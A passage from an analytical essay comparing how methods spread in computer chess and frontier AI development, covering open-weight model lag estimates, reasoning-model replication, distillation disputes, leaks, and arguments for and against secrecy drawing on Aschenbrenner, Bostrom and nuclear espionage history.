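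The 0.79 means that ten times the computing power multiplies the odds of a right answer by *e*^0.79, or 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The other terms can also be converted into computing power. The period term was 0.69 higher from mid-2024 on than before the autumn of 2023, so shared progress had the same effect as about 7.5 times the computing power (10^(0.69/0.79)). By the same calculation, Microsoft got as much from one operation as small developers got from about 60, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, got as much from one as small developers got from 2.3.

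Among the strongest models, though, computing power accounted for most of the progress. The top score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as many operations. This is where the change in log-odds came from:

| Source | Change |
|---|---|
| More computing power | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| The particular model | −1.3 |
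| Total | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues concluded that computing power explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while smaller models depend more on method. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to the drop.

The result for the strongest models depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's computing power. Closed developers rarely publish this figure, so the researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's later GPT-5, about a sixtieth as much. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimate, computing power would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, still the largest share, and the model would look much less wasteful. The researchers got similar results when they excluded outside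 estimates, but this also excluded large closed models.

The equation also cannot show how good OpenAI's secrets are. Its developer term is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, which is compatible with OpenAI using computing power anywhere from a fifth as well as small developers to 500 times as well. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain.

The developer term also stays constant over the whole period, so the equation cannot show how long a company kept a trick to itself before others copied it. A company's advantage may also come from something other than its own techniques, since Mertens and colleagues list training on a stronger "teacher" model as a possible cause. The main sample leaves out reasoning models, which do much of their computing while they answer. When the researchers added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on the computing power used in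 training, though this was still the biggest factor.

In the mathematical model of *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with small budgets eventually catch up because everyone benefits from better hardware, algorithms and data. Secret methods would slow them down but not stop them, as long as some progress continued to spread.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so the easiest lag to measure is the time between a closed model's release and the first open-weight model that matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the newest estimate, using an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model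 had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

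The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, and reports ability on a scale that works like Elo ratings. In its May 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as a closed model from the previous December.

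Three more estimates concern particular skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 hacking tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

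| Source | Models or period | Skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 to 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Long tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
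| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its report. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some private ones. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI cautions that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

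A bias in the other direction can make the lag look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often been lucky on the test. If testers run more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to get that lucky score early.

None of these methods counts the time a model spends inside the company before release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations that defend software against attacks. Five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download, had similarly strong cyber abilities. Restricting access gave defenders a head start of months, and Anthropic had expected no more than that.

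The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months in 2026. Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose from three months to four. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo in 2026.

### How reasoning models spread

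A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for good results, and that the model did better the longer it reasoned. The company did not publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. It gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version.

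| Date | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview, closed |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, on its website only |
| Late November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview, open-weight but weaker than o1 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, closed |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1, open-weight, with a paper on its training |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi k1.5, closed, with a paper on its training |
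| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, closed |

R1 came 130 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek's paper described the central part of the training in enough detail to repeat:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question.
2. It writes a group of attempts, each with its own reasoning.
3. The program gives every correct attempt a reward.
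4. The training makes attempts that beat the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25, so a right attempt scores 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives the strength of each adjustment, +1.7 for a right attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. Training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer. DeepSeek reported that this method raised one model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%.

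DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. DeepSeek therefore did not need to know OpenAI's method, though o1-preview gave every developer good evidence that the approach worked at a large scale. Moonshot published a paper describing similar training on the same day as DeepSeek's, so at least two teams had developed the approach separately.

The last step, replicating the published recipe, took days. By 24 January, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced the effect with a small model on an arithmetic game for less than $30. That was a toy version, and matching R1 still required a strong base model and far more computing power. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil estimated at the end of January that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

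OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release it until April 2025. Measuring the lag by release dates leaves out those four months.

### What the companies stopped publishing

Papers used to spread important methods quickly. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text used to train them. They recommended about 20 tokens per weight for a given budget, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had used fewer than two. Eleven months later Meta released its first Llama models, and the largest had used about 22. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models have used about 20 times as much data per weight as the 2022 rule recommends.

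In 2020 OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and the mixture of its training data. In March 2023 it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google published the size of PaLM in 2022 but withheld that of PaLM 2 in May 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

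Outsiders now have to guess at facts that developers used to publish in their papers, as Mertens and colleagues did. Epoch AI's data include the computing power used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but not GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight developers publish more, but they keep secrets too. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

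### People who change companies

Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed. Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei co-wrote, with six others, OpenAI's 2020 paper on how performance grows with computing power, the starting point for the equation Mertens and colleagues use. Brown was also the first author of the GPT-3 paper. All four helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic opened its first model, Claude, to customers in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

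It is hard to tell how much of that speed came from the founders' experience, because Anthropic also raised a great deal of money and could read the same papers as everyone else. Companies can't do much to prevent such moves, because most of the leading American developers are in California, where courts do not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

### Distillation from a rival's model

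A company can hide its weights and methods, but it has to show customers its model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material. That is about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy ordinary customer might have, which helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

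OpenAI made similar accusations. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In September it also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

That month Anthropic described five distillation campaigns totalling nearly 200 million exchanges, about 12 times the February figure, and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Several US agencies jointly warned about six Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry's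 spokesperson also described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use too, which is more a defence of the practice than a denial that it happened.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify it. Anthropic and OpenAI can count the requests they receive, but they can't see what a rival did with the answers, and both have a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese competitors. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models.

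### Rediscovery, leaks and theft

A rival may also find a secret method independently, as DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have done with the training of reasoning models. They had a hint, however, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked. Rivals often get such a hint from a release, even if the company publishes nothing about its methods.

Leaked weights are different because whoever gets them has the model's abilities immediately, without having to understand how it was trained. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama models only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not get the copies back.

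A thief could also try to steal plans and ideas. For example, a microphone hidden in a room where executives meet could record decisions about what to build and which methods to use, and a rival could act on those decisions without copying any files.

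## Does the comparison between chess engines and frontier AI developers hold?

Methods spread in both chess and AI through conversation, publication, copied outputs and independent rediscovery. Some differences between the two fields help an AI company keep a secret longer than a chess programmer could, while others make its secrets leak faster or matter less.

### The cost of copying

Anyone who understood late move reductions could add them to an engine and test them on a home computer. But an AI developer that learns a rival's method still needs enough computing power to use it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train another model,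 and the leader would keep improving during that time.

Better methods do reduce the computing power a developer needs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), puts the saving at roughly threefold a year for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth about 25 months of progress in methods. A developer with a tenth of the leader's hardware would stay behind even if it knew everything the leader knew. This favours the companies with the most hardware and makes their secrets less important.

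Stolen weights are an exception, because the thief benefits from all the computing that went into training. He still needs expensive processors to run the model for many users.

### What outsiders can inspect

Rybka's methods became known because every customer had a copy of the program, which could be disassembled. AI companies that run their models on their own servers send customers only answers, which helps them keep their methods secret for longer. Computer chess offers little evidence about secrets kept this way, because few authors kept their engines on servers. Torch came closest, but it never passed Stockfish, so rivals had little reason to try to uncover its methods.

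Outsiders can still train their own models on a frontier model's answers, a method called distillation. Google complained that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out what makes it work so well, according to Fast Company Middle East. Epoch AI thinks distillation may cut the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, though probably not by a factor of ten. How well the new model performs depends heavily on its size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion weights trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

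A company can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in mathematics months before the company planned to release it. A chess author who held back his best engine had less to sell, but an AI company can sell a weaker model and use the stronger one for its own research.

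### The measure of success

Karatekin (2026), in *Modern Chess AI Development*, lists the features that made chess a good testbed: precise rules, unambiguous results and strength that anyone can measure statistically. A chess programmer could therefore test a rumoured technique in days, but an AI researcher may need a large experiment, and a method that helps a small model may not help a big one. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying had not removed their need for experiments.

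Methods spread more slowly without a reliable score that is easy to obtain. It is also harder to see who is ahead, since the measured lag depends so much on the choice of tests. A company that doesn't know the size of its lead can't easily judge whether it has time to slow down.

Copying can be fast in AI too when success is easy to measure. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had a clear score because its predictions could be compared with the real shapes determined in laboratories. A small academic team came close to reproducing the program within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

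### The number of people who know

Vasik Rajlich wrote Rybka largely by himself, so only a few people could have revealed its methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people at the leading AI companies had access to the most important secrets. He thought only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough.

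Brass-Gershovich and his colleagues at RAND explain why such secrets are hard to contain. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation or read off a screen. The researchers counted 44 ways an attacker could get them. The experts they consulted thought methods relying on people, such as recruiting an insider, were highly feasible even for weak attackers.

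According to an indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, a Google engineer pasted source code into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier AI companies have lost research secrets to theft. Researchers also move between employers, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concludes from this that breakthroughs rarely stay in one institution or country.

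AI involves many more people than computer chess, so its secrets should leak faster. Aschenbrenner's counterexample is quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical strategies. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. Unlike AI developers, though, these firms don't have to show the public what their methods can do.

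### Volunteers

Stockfish's open code attracted hundreds of helpers, who also lent their computers through Fishtest. Volunteers could not supply enough computing power to train a frontier language model. By November 2026, Stockfish's volunteers had donated 20,900 years of processor time. Even if each processor core performed 100 billion operations a second, a generous figure for an ordinary core, that would come to about 6.6 × 10²² operations. Meta used about 13 times as many to train Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model.

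Open-weight models therefore depend on companies that pay for the training and can change their minds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep the weights of its next model private and release open versions "eventually". Baidu, a Chinese company, moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1. Stockfish's maintainers could not make the engine closed as Meta can with its models, because it contains work that many people contributed under the GPL.

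The chess record is therefore weak evidence about whether an open project could win in AI. But openness does help AI companies recruit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations.

### Feedback

A chess engine can help develop its successor by playing test games and scoring positions, but it can't propose a new pruning rule or write the code for one. An AI model can do both, and its developer can use it before anyone else.

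A developer whose models speed up its own research could extend its lead. If it starts four months ahead of a rival and its model lets it work one and a half times as fast, it makes 18 months of progress in a year while the rival makes 12, and its lead grows to ten months. In April 2026 Epoch AI called such gains "not game-changing" so far but expected that to change within a few years. Selling the model to rivals would share the gain with them, but the leader could keep more of the benefit if it had more processors to run copies on.

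No chess engine extended its lead by inventing better methods itself. If AI models start to do this, the time that chess rivals needed to catch up will be a poor guide to how long rival AI developers will need.

### The case for guarding methods

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should protect AI methods as it protects military secrets. He expected the methods to improve about threefold a year, and thought American companies could build an advantage worth 10 to 100 times the computing power if they kept their discoveries secret. By his estimate, US export controls on chips raise Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold, so a leaked method that cut the computing needed by the same factor would cancel the controls' effect. He also expected companies to run out of text for training and then need new methods. They were already developing these, so he wanted them to secure their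 methods years before their weights.

He argued that companies won't do enough on their own, because a company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security loses ground to its competitors. The country would still be better off if all of them accepted it. Even together, private companies could not withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, so he wanted government vetting of staff, isolated offices and data centres with no outside connection.

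His figure of 10 to 100 times depends on how long secrets last. At a threefold gain each year, a company needs about two years to build a tenfold advantage and about four to build a hundredfold one. Here is the advantage for three delays from chess and AI:

| What came out | Delay | Advantage in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Training of reasoning models, from o1-preview to DeepSeek's R1 | 4 months | 1.5 times |
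| Rybka 3's methods, from its release to IPPOLIT's source | 9 months | 2.3 times |
| Rybka 1.0 beta's methods, from its release to Strelka's source | 25 months | 10 times |

These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that the leader makes all the progress in the field and that its rivals learn nothing until the end.

Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fall far behind once companies stopped publishing, but they have stayed within months of the closed ones. He could attribute this to leaked secrets, but the secrets may have been worth little to begin with. Mertens and colleagues attributed most of the differences at the frontier to computing power. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce", since open-weight developers are close behind them with less computing power and worse data. If the secrets leaked,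 better security would lengthen the closed models' lead. If they were worth little, it would mostly slow research down. The measured lag can't show which explanation is right.

How much a company must do to stay secure depends on the attacker. Brass-Gershovich and his colleagues define five levels of protection, and the lower ones are mostly good practice that companies can afford. At the top two, a company would have to isolate its facilities, vet its staff intensively, and restrict their travel and communication. It might also need government help and years of preparation.

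Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a different reason for secrecy. In an email of 2 January 2016, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, he discussed a "hard takeoff", a sudden rise in an AI system's abilities. He wrote that if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the result, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

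OpenAI (2024) published this passage in its dispute with Elon Musk, another co-founder, who had replied "Yup" to it. The quotation in the main statement omits Sutskever's next remark, which Willison (2024) gives in full, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". His safety argument depends on the sudden takeoff but not on that motive. If abilities rise gradually, other developers and governments have more time to notice an unsafe system and respond.

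### The case for openness

Computer security specialists have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it. They accept that hiding a well-built system makes it harder to attack, but argue that relying on secrecy gives designers a false sense of security and stops outsiders from finding flaws. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws they find.

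This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine an AI system's safeguards. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner's concern that a rival will use the design to build its own system, because Kerckhoffs was concerned with an enemy using the design to break in.

Advocates of openness also say it speeds up progress. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits, so open societies will outdo secretive ones in technology. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* quotes his definition of openness as public access to the information needed "for the making of public decisions". A government could meet that definition without publishing anyone's source code.

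Bostrom found it uncertain how openness affects progress. Shared research saves rivals from repeating each other's work, but a company that has to give away its discoveries earns less from making them. Chess authors who sold their engines complained of the same problem. Some companies can still profit from a freely available idea because they own something it makes more valuable. ChessBase, for example, owned an interface that could run Stockfish.

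The remaining argument is about power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that if people got their information through a few companies' closed systems, the dangers would be considerably greater than any imagined catastrophe from open ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him in its summary of the debate. Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time, so he was also defending his employer's strategy.

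Recent events in the United States support part of this concern. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had shown its framework for reviewing new models to the largest companies but had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unclear which models it covered. The White House could publish the rules without giving away anyone's methods.

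### Why Bostrom separates the effects

Bostrom argues that openness affects safety through competition. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and the race becomes closer. In a close race, a developer that pauses, or accepts a slower but safer system, may lose first place to a less careful one. He gives the example of a team that needs six more months to build and test its controls after the rest of the system works. Researchers measure a lag of three to eight months for open-weight models, so such a team might have just enough time or far too little.

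On the other hand, a close race makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. More openness about algorithms would also shift influence towards whoever can afford the hardware, which in Bostrom's view means existing governments and wealthy institutions more than a single lucky laboratory. He did not think these effects settle whether openness is good or bad overall. But he favoured openness about safety methods and a developer's goals, because outsiders could then contribute to the safety work and check the plans. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technology, uses his distinction between strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, and technical information, such as source code.

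### What nuclear spying saved

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a second test of how well secrecy works. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union copied it for its first test in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that without spying the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. By that estimate, spying shortened the American lead from six or seven years to four.

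Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he agrees that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it is also a guess.

Despite its spying, the Soviet Union still had to produce the explosive material, which had taken most of the Manhattan Project's effort. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power. The stolen design did help the Soviet Union cope with a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, whose supply the Western Allies had cornered, because the ore it had was good enough for making plutonium. Similarly, an AI method that needs less computing power could weaken controls on chips.

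The United States also gave information away. Five days after bombing Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out key details. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to protect the most advanced technical secrets, while his critics thought a general outline would save the Soviets time. Gordin thinks the critics were mostly right. OpenAI gave rivals a similar outline when it showed that reasoning models worked.

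Aschenbrenner's favourite case is Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurement showing that graphite could be used in a reactor, which Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite couldn't be used, and the German project turned to heavy water. Fermi's silence mattered because Bothe had made a mistake and had no published figure to compare with his own. It would have made very little difference to a German team that had measured correctly.

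Measures against spying also did harm. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, on unproven allegations of espionage, and he then built China's missile systems. The historian Alex Wellerstein warns that controls on information, once in place, "don't go away fast".

### Four reasons to keep a secret

Developers and governments may keep AI methods secret for profit, to stay ahead of rivals, to gain time for safety work or to prevent misuse. Chess provides good evidence about profit. Closed engines supported their authors for years, but they were worth little to buyers once a free engine was as strong. AI companies are less exposed to this because someone has to pay for the processors that run even a free model, so companies can charge for running a model whose methods everyone knows.

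Chess also provides direct evidence about leads. Engine authors kept their methods secret for months or a couple of years, and those who led longest kept releasing stronger versions. The rating lists can't show how much longer Rybka's secrets would have lasted if the engine had been available only on a server, or how a lead would develop if the leading engine could do research.

Nobody in computer chess used a lead to make an engine safer, so the record can't show whether a company would. But leaders that stopped improving, such as Houdini, lost first place to rivals who kept working, which fits Bostrom's worry about pausing. In a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger is greatest when rivals are hostile and the leader is only slightly ahead. But a longer lead may not always be safer. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found cases in which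 a hostile rival that is far behind gives up safety precautions because it has no other chance of winning.

Computer chess provides no useful evidence on misuse. The nearest equivalent is cheating in games, and hiding the strongest engine wouldn't prevent that, because a cheat can beat any human with a much weaker one. In AI, secrecy may give defenders time even if it doesn't last. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that at least three companies had told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The government asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, but it is unclear whether all of them paused.

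The companies and the government kept this secret for months. But OpenAI and Anthropic had independently found weaknesses in existing encryption, so another developer could probably find them too. The National Security Agency then publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, while the two companies kept the details secret. Security researchers often do the same with software flaws, withholding the details until users have had time to protect themselves.
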